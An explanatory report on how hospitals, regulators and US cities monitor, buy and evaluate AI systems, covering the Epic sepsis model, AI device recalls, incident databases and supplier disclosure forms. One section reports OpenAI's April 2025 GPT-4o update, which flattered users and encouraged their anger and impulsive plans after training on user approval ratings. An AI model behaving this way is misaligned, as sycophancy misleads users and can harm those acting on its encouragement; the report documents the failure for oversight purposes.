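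Most hospitals that use predictive AI share responsibility for evaluating it among several groups. In 2024, 74% named more than one body as accountable, and a quarter named four. Two-thirds had a committee for predictive AI, while 41% named IT staff and 3% named nobody. ONC compares this with banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the same models. That arrangement works only if each group knows what it is responsible for, and the survey does not cover who may switch a model off.

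### Generative AI arrived before the monitoring figures

In 2024, hospitals that monitored most of their predictive models were about as likely to already use generative AI as hospitals that did not. Everson and colleagues found generative AI in the record systems of 40.4% of the first group and 39.4% of the second. Among hospitals that used both generative AI and predictive models, about 46% did not monitor most of their predictive models.

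The supplier seems to have mattered more. Among hospitals with predictive AI from their record-system supplier, 47.7% already had generative AI, compared with 12.1% of hospitals that used only predictive models from other sources. However, hospitals that monitored their models were much more likely than those that didn't to plan to adopt generative AI in the following year (39.4% against 17.5%). Everson and colleagues think some of these hospitals were waiting for better evidence.

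*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports results from 2,203 hospitals in the 2025 survey. In that survey, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. The paper describes the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 figure covered only tools inside the record system. Counting only those tools in both years, use nearly doubled, from 31.5% to 61%.

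Hospitals get most of their generative AI from outside companies. Of the hospitals that used it in 2025, 85% had tools from suppliers other than their record-system company, 61% had tools from that company and 29% had tools they had developed themselves. Richwine and colleagues think that "self-developed" AI mostly means a modified commercial model, such as one with instructions written by the hospital. If so, even some hospitals that describe themselves as developers depend on a supplier for the underlying model.

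The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asks about evaluation and monitoring, separately for predictive and generative AI. It also asks what share of a hospital's tools have information available to the hospital on training data, test results and intended use, and whether the people who use the tools receive that information. Richwine and colleagues give no results on evaluation or monitoring, so the 2024 figures appear to be the latest published national results on monitoring, and they cover only predictive models.

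The American Hospital Association's questionnaire (2026) keeps the monitoring questions and adds AI agents, which complete tasks such as scheduling on their own. It no longer asks whether information about a tool reaches its users. It also puts tools from outside suppliers and tools the hospital developed itself in one column, which will make it harder to link monitoring to whether a tool was purchased.

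### What the answers leave out

The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Huang and colleagues found that the hospitals that did not respond were more often small, rural and independent. All these analyses correct for this by weighting, so if only a quarter of hospitals of a certain kind reply, each reply counts four times. But weighting cannot correct the results if hospitals with monitoring to report are more likely to reply than otherwise similar hospitals. Suppose 58% of the model users that replied monitored most of their models, but only 40% of those that did not reply did so. At the 2024 response rate, the true national share would then be about 49%.

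The three analyses of 2024 monitoring have consistent findings partly because they use the same survey answers, which nobody checked against hospital records. Usually one person answered for the whole hospital. The form includes a question about whether the chief information officer has reviewed the answers if someone else completed it, but no question about whether the clinicians who use the models agree with them.

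The main question is also worded very broadly. "Post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" covers both a hospital that compared a tool's scores with patient outcomes once, a month after installation, and one that updates a control chart every week. The survey does not record how often hospitals check, what they find, what they do about it, or whether patients fare better where monitoring is more thorough.

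### What monitoring means to radiologists

Interviews give a better idea of what hospitals actually do. Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists, six in the US and ten in Europe, between April and June 2024. The interviews also cover image reading, which the national survey did not list among the uses of AI until 2025. That year, 55% of US hospitals used AI to help interpret images, and 73% of those hospitals got it only from sources other than their record-system supplier.

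Ten of the 16 radiologists were not monitoring AI, mostly because their projects were still in early evaluation. Much of what they told Chow and colleagues is therefore about how they tested a product before full use and how they might keep testing it afterwards.

The most common method was to compare the AI's results with the radiologists' written reports for past cases. At one site, radiologists added a structured code to each chest X-ray report to make the comparison easier. This method treats the report as the correct answer, which is reasonable if the radiologist wrote it without seeing the AI's result. If the radiologist could see the result, they may have repeated the AI's mistake in the report, and the comparison would then count the AI as correct.

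Other sites relied on users to flag errors. Radiologists saved doubtful cases in a special folder or scanned a QR code to fill in a form, and a local lead reviewed the cases and passed them to the supplier. For products that measure organs, a clinician checked and corrected each measurement, and staff discussed the corrections at a governance meeting. Two participants surveyed patients or referring doctors. Only one participant described automated analysis of written reports, and Chow and colleagues found little use of statistical methods such as tracking changes in inputs.

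Lack of time was the most common complaint. One radiologist said of this work, "I had to do it voluntarily without getting paid". Support from suppliers varied, and another participant said, "we were offered no monitoring suggestions by the vendor". Some suppliers wanted to help but sometimes could not, because hospitals' rules on patient data restricted what they could see. One participant also wanted a definition of an "AI adverse event", because without one it is unclear what a hospital should report to the supplier.

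Most participants thought that hospitals and suppliers should share responsibility. Several thought the hospital should take more of it, because hospitals have the duty of care to patients and suppliers should not "mark their own homework". Two thought that suppliers should compensate hospitals for performance data, for instance with a discount. This might address the incentive problem raised at the NIST workshops, though a discount would also give the hospital a reason not to upset the supplier.

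Chow and colleagues interviewed only 16 people, too few to show how common any practice is. They chose radiologists with experience of or an interest in AI, and 20 of the 36 they approached did not take part. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of the participants, which may have made some of them more open and others more tactful about suppliers. A larger survey that they cite, by Becker and colleagues in 2022, had a similar result. In that survey, 58.4% of the 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnostic accuracy with the radiologists' diagnoses.

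Some participants wanted hospitals to pool the work. In the UK, regional imaging networks link several hospital trusts, and one radiologist suggested that these networks could buy AI jointly and build shared sets of test images. Another thought regional governance would keep individual trusts from being overstretched, although a third warned that regional decisions may not match what a local department needs. In the national US survey, independent hospitals monitor least. They have no head office to do it for them and would probably gain most from pooling the work.

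## Failures found after release: case studies, recalls and incident reports

The hospital survey does not cover failures after release, so learning about them requires following individual products. The best documented product is closely related to the deterioration tool.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. Epic developed the model on data from three health-care organisations and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

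In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis model's alerts because nurses reported getting too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later measured alerts in four health systems. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before a system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The daily number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker, but the study did not measure accuracy.

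*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) evaluates the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays, but only about one alert in eight was right, and it missed 67% of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. In 183 of the stays with sepsis (7%), it identified patients whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, the group for whom an alert is most useful.

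In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap between the two AUROC figures. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

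Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters, using 77,582 stays at the same medical centre.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
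| Only those before any sign that doctors were testing for or treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranks patients slightly worse than chance. Part of the drop may be because less data is available early in a stay. Still, all three rows describe the same model in the same hospital, so an AUROC means little to a buyer who doesn't know which predictions it was calculated from.

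Epic disputed the 2021 findings. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the company objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had ignored two published studies. If the first objection refers to calibration in the strict sense, it is weak, because calibration does not affect the AUROC. The second is stronger, and Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own definition, but an alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics does little for the patient.

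Epic released a second version in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that development began in February 2021, four months before the 2021 study appeared. The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and customers can each train it on their own records.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time the supplier's figure, 0.83 to 0.86, was close to what outsiders found. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, roughly twice the share for the old version. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan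 and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour. If the model catches 60% of the remaining cases, it catches about 42% of all cases in advance. The measured accuracy may also be somewhat inflated, because alerts can prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis.

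An AI system can stay in use for years after its faults are published. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the first version. Another 95, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version, six months before its first large outside validation was published.

A hospital can also test a model before switching it on. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, trained the second version on its own records and then ran it for almost six months without showing anyone the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used. Doctors who suspect sepsis often start by ordering a lactate test. When only predictions made before that order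 were counted, the AUROC for the definition used to train the model fell from 0.89 to 0.75. At one possible threshold, the model would catch 82% of cases, and 11% of its alerts would be correct. The first version at Michigan had about the same share of correct alerts but caught only 33% of cases. The comparison is rough because the patients and definitions differ, but it suggests that hospitals that upgrade will miss fewer cases without necessarily having fewer false alarms.

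### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,451 AI-enabled medical devices by the end of 2025 (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*). Nearly all reach the market through the 510(k) route, which does not require the maker to test the device on patients in a forward-looking study. In a recall, the maker corrects or withdraws a device, and for software the correction is often an update.

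Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 authorised devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found that 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delay or loss of function. More than half of the recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

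Of the 182 recalls, 43% began within a year of clearance, but this figure may overstate how early recalls tend to happen, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late one. Allowing for length of follow-up, Lee and colleagues estimated that 96.6% of devices would remain free of recalls after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. That share therefore fell by 3.4 percentage points in the first year, about 1.6 a year over the next two years and 0.9 a year over the two after that. This pattern fits faults that were present at release and came to light in ordinary use. It gives little support to the idea that drift causes most recalls, although drift may go unrecorded.

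Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed a slightly earlier list of 903 devices. Makers had recalled 43 (4.8%), a median of 458 days after authorisation. The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. A recalled "AI device" may therefore have had a faulty cable or battery, and neither study separates such faults from model failures.

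Ren and colleagues also searched the FDA's database of adverse-event reports and the safety notices that makers publish in 18 European countries. They found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by product name and may have missed some reports, but a hospital that relied on public warnings would have had none for about half of the devices. Among the recalled devices with reports, the most common problem was how people used them, which affected 12 devices.

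### What adverse-event reports leave out

A device maker must report to the FDA any death or serious injury that its product may have contributed to, and any malfunction that could cause one if it recurred. Doctors and patients may also report. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on AI-enabled devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of them.

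Every report lacked the location of the event. The date was missing from 32% of reports, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. These gaps are serious for AI because its accuracy depends on where and on whom people use it.

The categories are also unreliable. The FDA's files classed two events as deaths, but in both cases the family either said the device was not involved or gave no sign that it was. Another event, classed as an injury, followed a false negative heart scan analysis, which the maker traced to a human analyst's mistake. Another review, *From model failure to system harm* (2026), cites a study of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which 16% described actual harm and 4% near misses.

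The largest gap arises because the form records one event at a time. If the deterioration tool gives a patient an 80% risk and the patient stays well, nothing has malfunctioned, since one in five such patients should stay well. If it gives 100 patients an 80% risk and only 30 deteriorate, the tool is badly wrong, but no single case shows this, so nobody has an event to report. Babic and colleagues conclude that the system has no way to record drift. It also has no way to record that a tool is so unhelpful that doctors ignore it.

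*Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that regulators' databases have no codes for AI, so people had to screen reports by hand to assemble evidence from different countries.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI gives its own account of a much faster failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

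Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and people in a trial with a small share of users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that measured flattery, and it released the update because of the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision.

One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to prefer agreeable answers, so this signal probably weakened other signals that had limited flattery. The user trial had the same flaw because it also measured what people liked.

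OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression. OpenAI had expected the original update to be subtle and had not announced it, so a company whose staff relied on ChatGPT had no reason to run its own checks that weekend.

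### Waymo's freeway pause

Waymo is both the supplier and the deployer of the driving system in its taxis. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports these events and the company's statement that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything.

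The same article describes Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is much better evidence than exists for the sepsis model or the recalled devices, because it includes both the amount of use and a comparison with human drivers. However, Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable.

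The crash figure and the freeway pause are compatible. Driving into a closed lane without hitting anyone does not count as an injury crash, even if road workers are standing further along. An average over all miles can also hide poor performance in a rare situation. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that one of the company's two new recalls still had no fix by the end of November. A low average crash rate, even if accurate, does not make such faults acceptable.

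### Who notices, and how soon

The cases differ widely in how long a fault went unnoticed and in what the people who noticed it were able to establish.

| Who noticed | Example | Delay | What they could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | OpenAI reviews feedback on GPT-4o | About two days after full release | How many users the flattery had harmed |
| Deployer's staff | Nurses at Michigan report too many sepsis alerts | Three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient | Whether the alerts were wrong |
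| Researchers | Michigan's study of the sepsis model | About three years after the model's release | Whether other hospitals had the same problem |
| Regulator | California bars Waymo from freeways | Not published | How often cars make the same mistake elsewhere |

Suppliers that run their own service can find and fix faults quickly, since they see complaints from every customer at once and can reverse a change for everybody. Speed also depends on the kind of fault, because any user can recognise flattery in a single answer, but a missed case of sepsis becomes visible only when somebody compares the model's scores with patient outcomes.

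The Michigan study, often described as independent, is closer to second-party assurance in the ISO and IEC scheme. The researchers were independent of Epic, but they worked for a university whose hospitals used the model, which is how they had both the scores and the patient records.

Journalists seldom have patient data, though they can obtain it. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by the health news outlet STAT, which found that the sepsis model's accuracy had dropped significantly over time. More often, the press spreads other people's findings, which is useful to buyers, who may never read a medical journal.

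The person who first noticed the fault in a recalled device is usually unknown. The 458-day figure measures the time until the recall began, and neither recall study reports when someone first noticed the fault or whether that person worked for the manufacturer or a hospital.

### Public incident databases

Several organisations collect reports of all kinds of AI failures. The AI Incident Database, for example, accepts reports from anyone and groups those about the same matter into one "incident". It covers products that no safety regulator monitors, and buyers can search it for a supplier's name before signing a contract. Users can also find faults in one industry that resemble earlier faults in another.

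Most incident database entries depend on somebody having written about the failure. In the AI Incident Database, *Report 3012* is the Becker's article on the new version of Epic's sepsis model, listed under an incident about the model's high error rates. That one incident covers a product used in hundreds of hospitals and an unknown number of missed cases, but a single robotaxi blocking a street could also count as one incident.

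Incident databases built from news reports over-represent events that are sudden, visible and easy to photograph. Suppose journalists cover one in ten of 400 robotaxi mishaps and one in 1,000 of 5,000 failures of hospital AI tools. The database would then hold 40 entries on robotaxis and five on hospital tools, although the hospital tools had more than twelve times as many failures. A rise in entries from year to year is also hard to interpret, because more people may be using AI or more reporters may be writing about it. Such databases are good for learning how systems fail, but they are a poor guide to which systems fail most.

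### Missing denominators and missing comparisons

Most public records give the number of failures but not the number of uses, so a failure rate can't be calculated from them. Babic and colleagues studied 275 reports about the glucose monitor and two about a remote patient-monitoring platform, both involving emergency alerts that never reached the right people. If the monitor had taken ten million readings and the platform had sent 10,000 alerts (both figures are invented), the monitor would have one report per 36,000 or so uses and the platform one per 5,000, a rate about seven times higher.

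Even a true rate of reports would partly depend on how honestly makers report faults. Babic and colleagues suggest that the makers with the most reports may be the most diligent. The same doubt applies to recalls. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and they suggest that investors may push these companies to release products too early. However, these companies may also sell more units and have larger departments for finding and reporting faults.

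Testing before release could have caught some of these failures. Michigan's researchers found the sepsis model's weakness in stored scores and records, so a hospital could have found it by running the model silently for some months before using it, as Mass General Brigham later did with the second version. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was off before the release. The surge in sepsis alerts is the clearest case here for monitoring in use, because no test on records from 2019 could have included the patients who filled hospitals in April 2020.

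Studies of recalls offer some evidence that better early testing helps. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty. Ren and colleagues found a weaker association. They estimated that devices with missing information on clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study, but the 95% interval, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference. Some devices with a study were also recalled. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), they made up 13 of the 43 recalled devices, though only four of the 13 came with details of the study's design.

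Companies that skip clinical studies may also be careless in other ways, so these figures cannot show that a study would have prevented the recalls. The records that people use to judge early testing also omit its successes, because no recall or incident report follows when a test catches a fault and the supplier repairs it before release. A fair comparison would count the faults found later in two groups of similar products or hospitals, one with thorough testing before use and one without.

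## What public buyers ask and what AI suppliers disclose

Buyers have the most influence over a supplier before they sign a contract, when they can still ask for test results or walk away. The best evidence on how they use that chance comes from US cities. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven cities, held between December 2023 and June 2024, and on the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where available. Most of the 19 worked in technology or innovation departments. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves, so they depended on suppliers.

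### Six purchasing steps and the ways around them

US cities buy AI under rules written for everything from pencils to school buses. The full process has roughly six steps, and the table compares it with two shortcuts. An employee can use a tool that is free or costs too little to require a competition among suppliers. A city can also adopt a contract the supplier already has with another government, a practice buyers call "piggybacking".

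| Step | Full process | Free or low-cost tool | Another government's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The city defines the problem and asks whether AI would help | One employee may decide alone | The city still has to decide what it needs |
| Request for proposals | The city publishes its needs and its questions for suppliers | Skipped | Skipped |
| Evaluation | Staff score the proposals and invite the best suppliers to demonstrate their products | Skipped | Skipped, or left to the other government |
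| Contract | The two sides agree on price, duties and liability | The city accepts the supplier's terms of use | The city often adds no terms of its own |
| Development and testing | The supplier adapts the product, and the city may test it | The product usually comes ready-made | Depends on the product |
| Use | Staff use the system and the city oversees the supplier | Nobody else in the city may know about it | The borrowed terms decide what help the city can demand |

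Even the full purchasing process can leave out the questions that matter most for AI. In one city, ten employees score each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then choose three suppliers for a live demonstration. Technology staff commonly check security, ease of use and whether the product works with existing systems. They do not usually ask whether it works for people unlike those in its training data, because buyers tend to assume that ordinary software does what its programmers intended.

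The shortcuts remove even these checks. City rules let employees make small purchases at their own discretion with a government payment card. Price is a poor measure of risk for AI, though a procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that the price limit is a way of sorting projects by risk. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. Another participant described an employee who used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its maker. Small subscriptions can also add up. If 200 employees each buy a $20-a-month writing assistant, the city spends $48,000 a year.

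Donations can avoid review in the same way. The software company Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology free of charge.

Piggybacking is harder to judge because it can spread good terms as well as bad ones. Members of the GovAI Coalition, a network of US public agencies that share tools for governing AI, had submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts by August 2025. A small city without a lawyer who understands AI might do better with one of these than with its own contract. But any tests the first buyer ran concerned its own residents, so the results may not apply to people in another city.

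AI can also arrive without a purchase, like the deterioration score that came with an update to the hospital's record system. Six of the 19 participants described trouble switching off AI features that suppliers had added to software their cities depended on. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), relying on earlier research, lists subscriptions and donations among the ways AI features enter public institutions without review. Grants put another organisation between the public funder and the supplier. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a paper on federal grants, points out that officials cannot attach conditions to AI spending until they know what counts as AI.

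Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI without a formal competition. This is plausible now that anyone can open a chatbot in a browser, but the researchers did not count purchases, and the cities may not have known how many they had made. One employee said their city had never bought anything related to AI, while coworkers said it had.

Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which can also cover free tools. An employee who wants a new tool fills in a form, and specialists decide how closely to examine the tool. They may approve a low-risk tool by the next day and spend their limited time on systems that affect people's rights or safety. Such a review works best where every request already passes through one central system. In one of the other cities, departments such as the police could buy technology without consulting the technology staff.

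### Signing before testing

The supplier kept the system behind a paywall, so the cities had to sign a contract and commit to paying before they could see how it performed on their own streets or with their own residents.

Suppose a city signs a three-year contract for gunshot detection at $100,000 a year and finds after four months that half of the alerts are false. If the contract sets no minimum accuracy, the supplier has not broken it. The city can stop using the system, but it may still owe about $267,000 for the remaining 32 months. It could ask to change the contract, but the supplier would have little reason to agree.

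Three participants regretted how they had negotiated a contract after harm emerged during use. Another city had trouble reaching its supplier and found that its contract included only five support calls. Cities often did not renegotiate their contracts, so a duty they forgot to include might be missing for years. A cheap pilot would let a city test a system first, and at least one city worked with university researchers to evaluate a pilot. But a pilot can also avoid review if its price is below the limit that triggers one.

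A reviewer who finds a problem before the contract is signed also needs the power to stop the purchase. In one city where official policy required an AI review, the reviewer refused a purchase after the supplier told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". Reviewers in other cities had no such power, and many purchases went ahead even though the suppliers had not met the city's standards. States may have the same problem. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reports that a survey by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, found that many of the new AI leadership posts in state governments lack staff, money and authority.

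### Who keeps checking after the purchase

Suppliers often gave the cities no performance evaluations once a system was in use. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system was still effective. The supplier shared no results and gave no advice on how to measure them, so city staff had to invent their own measures.

Four participants, all working in cities with more than 500,000 residents, said they evaluated AI systems themselves. Seven thought that monitoring and audits should be the supplier's job. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, and some may have been colleagues, but the result is consistent with the hospital survey, in which independent hospitals monitored less than those in large hospital systems.

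Some of those who did the work welcomed it. One chief information officer saw it as protection against selective reporting by the supplier and a way to build the city's own expertise. Others doubted they had the time or skills. Federal officials have similar worries, and Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026) lists continuous testing among the challenges they reported.

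Johnson and colleagues think that government employees should do most of the continuing work, because they are better placed to represent residents and decide what is worth measuring. Suppliers also have little reason to publish bad results about their own products. These are good reasons for the city to choose the measures and score the results, but the supplier should still provide logs and announce updates, which the city can't do for itself.

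These interviews probably give a favourable picture of US cities. The researchers started with contacts in four cities, who introduced them to people in three more, and over half of the participants worked in large cities. An employee who agrees to talk about AI purchasing for an hour has probably thought about it more than most. The cities were in their first year of trying new procedures, so some of the gaps may have closed since. The researchers did not interview suppliers.

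### What 39 suppliers wrote about their products

According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, the GovAI Coalition began because the city's staff, like those at other agencies, found suppliers hesitant to answer questions about privacy and the use of data. About 50 agencies attended the first meeting in November 2023. By August 2025 the coalition had more than 850 agencies.

The GovAI Coalition's main tool for questioning suppliers is its *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a form with 23 open questions. It asks what data the supplier used for training and testing, how well the system performs and when it performs poorly. For the period of use, it asks how often the supplier updates the model, whether the buyer can stay on the old version, and how the buyer can monitor performance and report problems. A hospital that has bought a deterioration tool would need answers to all of these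 questions.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 forms that suppliers had completed by October 2025. (Kuehnert was also the lead author of the separate study that counted tools by stage.) Two researchers scored how much the answers disclosed, using a 1 to 3 scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group.

The suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, 10 the middle one and seven the top one. Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of them mentioned a measure, such as accuracy. None got the top score for performance, which required results, a description of the method and a plan for testing again after updates. No supplier reported a test on a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products on the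 same cases.

Two suppliers' answers about training data differ in whether a buyer can act on them. The maker of an AI writing assistant said that it trains on a random sample of text from individual free accounts, after removing identifying details. Knowing this, a city can tell employees not to put residents' letters into the free version, and ask the supplier to confirm in writing that business accounts are exempt. The maker of a system that detects objects in city streets wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods" and had exceeded the industry's best standards. It did not say which cities the images came from, whether any were taken at night or in snow, or which standards it meant.

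A supplier's answer can include a number and still be hard to use. One supplier wrote that 79.5% of its internal chatbot's answers were correct and addressed the question, against a target of 90%. This is more candid than another chatbot supplier's claim of "high accuracy", and a buyer can infer from it that about one answer in five will be bad. But the supplier did not describe how it measured this. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 89% if the chatbot got 35 out of 44 questions right, or from about 78% to 81% if it got 1,590 out of 2,000 right. Even with the larger test, the figure would apply to a city only if its employees asked questions similar to those in the test.

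Some suppliers answered the question about performance with figures on business benefits, such as a 70% to 90% reduction in the time needed to write a report. A buyer may well want to know this, but time savings don't measure whether the reports are accurate.

Kuehnert and colleagues did not publish separate scores for the questions on updates and monitoring, which matter most after the sale. They mention one supplier that described its updates as "frequent", which does not help a city decide when to repeat its tests.

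The scores depend partly on the scorers' judgement. The scale was not designed for this form, so the two researchers decided which questions belonged under which heading and settled disagreements by discussion. They also read as experts looking for technical evidence, while a public employee might value a plain description of the product more highly. One employee told them that what mattered was how the AI would solve the problem, not how it worked.

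The 39 suppliers may be more open than most, since they had at least filled in the form. They had a commercial reason to do so, because suppliers must submit it to join the coalition. But they had little reason to answer precisely, because the coalition mainly checks that the form is complete, and vague answers are enough to complete it.

### Why suppliers say little

Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies. The suppliers worried about legal exposure and about competitors. One supplier participant said of the company's methods, "that's our edge". In the US, the public can request many government records, so a supplier must assume that rivals will read whatever it writes to a city. An earlier version of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, included a warning to suppliers that their answers might become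 public. Small firms without legal departments were especially cautious.

Other suppliers did not have the information. Many build their products on another company's general-purpose model, and that company does not tell them what data it used for training. Some wanted the form to offer a list of common models to choose from, so that they would not have to answer questions about a model they did not build.

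These reasons explain some of the gaps much better than others. A company may have good grounds for hiding its instructions to a model or how it adjusted the model for a task. But it could still publish how many cases it tested, where they came from and how many the product got wrong, without helping a competitor copy the product. A supplier that depends on another firm's model could do the same, because it can test its own finished product. When suppliers publish no performance results, it is therefore more likely that they did not run a suitable test, did not like the results or saw no advantage in reporting them.

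Many suppliers saw the form as an advertisement, while public employees hoped to use the same answers to judge quality and risk. One supplier wanted "more opportunity to showcase what differentiates" its product. The suppliers' view is understandable because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works as a conversation starter but not as an assessment. If a supplier writes that it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", the buyer can ask who the reviewers are, how many cases they see and how often they overrule the system. One privacy specialist recalled a supplier that gave imperfect answers but kept working on them with the agency, because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. The paper recommends that the coalition not award any quality certificate based on the form alone, and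 that buyers add independent audits, pilots or tests of their own.

This is sensible advice, but it rests on what participants said about a few good relationships. The study did not compare buyers that asked follow-up questions with buyers that did not, so it does not show how much more the first group learned. Buyers also need time and expertise to have these conversations, and no conversation will happen if an employee has simply signed up for a free tool. The researchers partnered with the coalition's leaders and recruited participants through the coalition. This gave them access to suppliers who might otherwise have refused, but it probably left out the companies and agencies least interested in disclosure.

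Other buyers could supply some of the information that suppliers leave out. Under the GovAI Coalition's plans for its registry, agencies would report which products they had used and review them. A review from a city that had run a chatbot for a year would contain evidence from actual use, written by an organization that isn't selling the product.

### Buyers who cannot judge the answers

More disclosure helps only if the buyer can interpret it. A privacy manager in a large city told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked suppliers for figures such as R-squared, the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains, but did not know what value would be good enough. The guidance available to cities deliberately leaves each buyer to set such thresholds. Other buyers did not know what to ask. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might give false information,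 and the supplier did not mention it.

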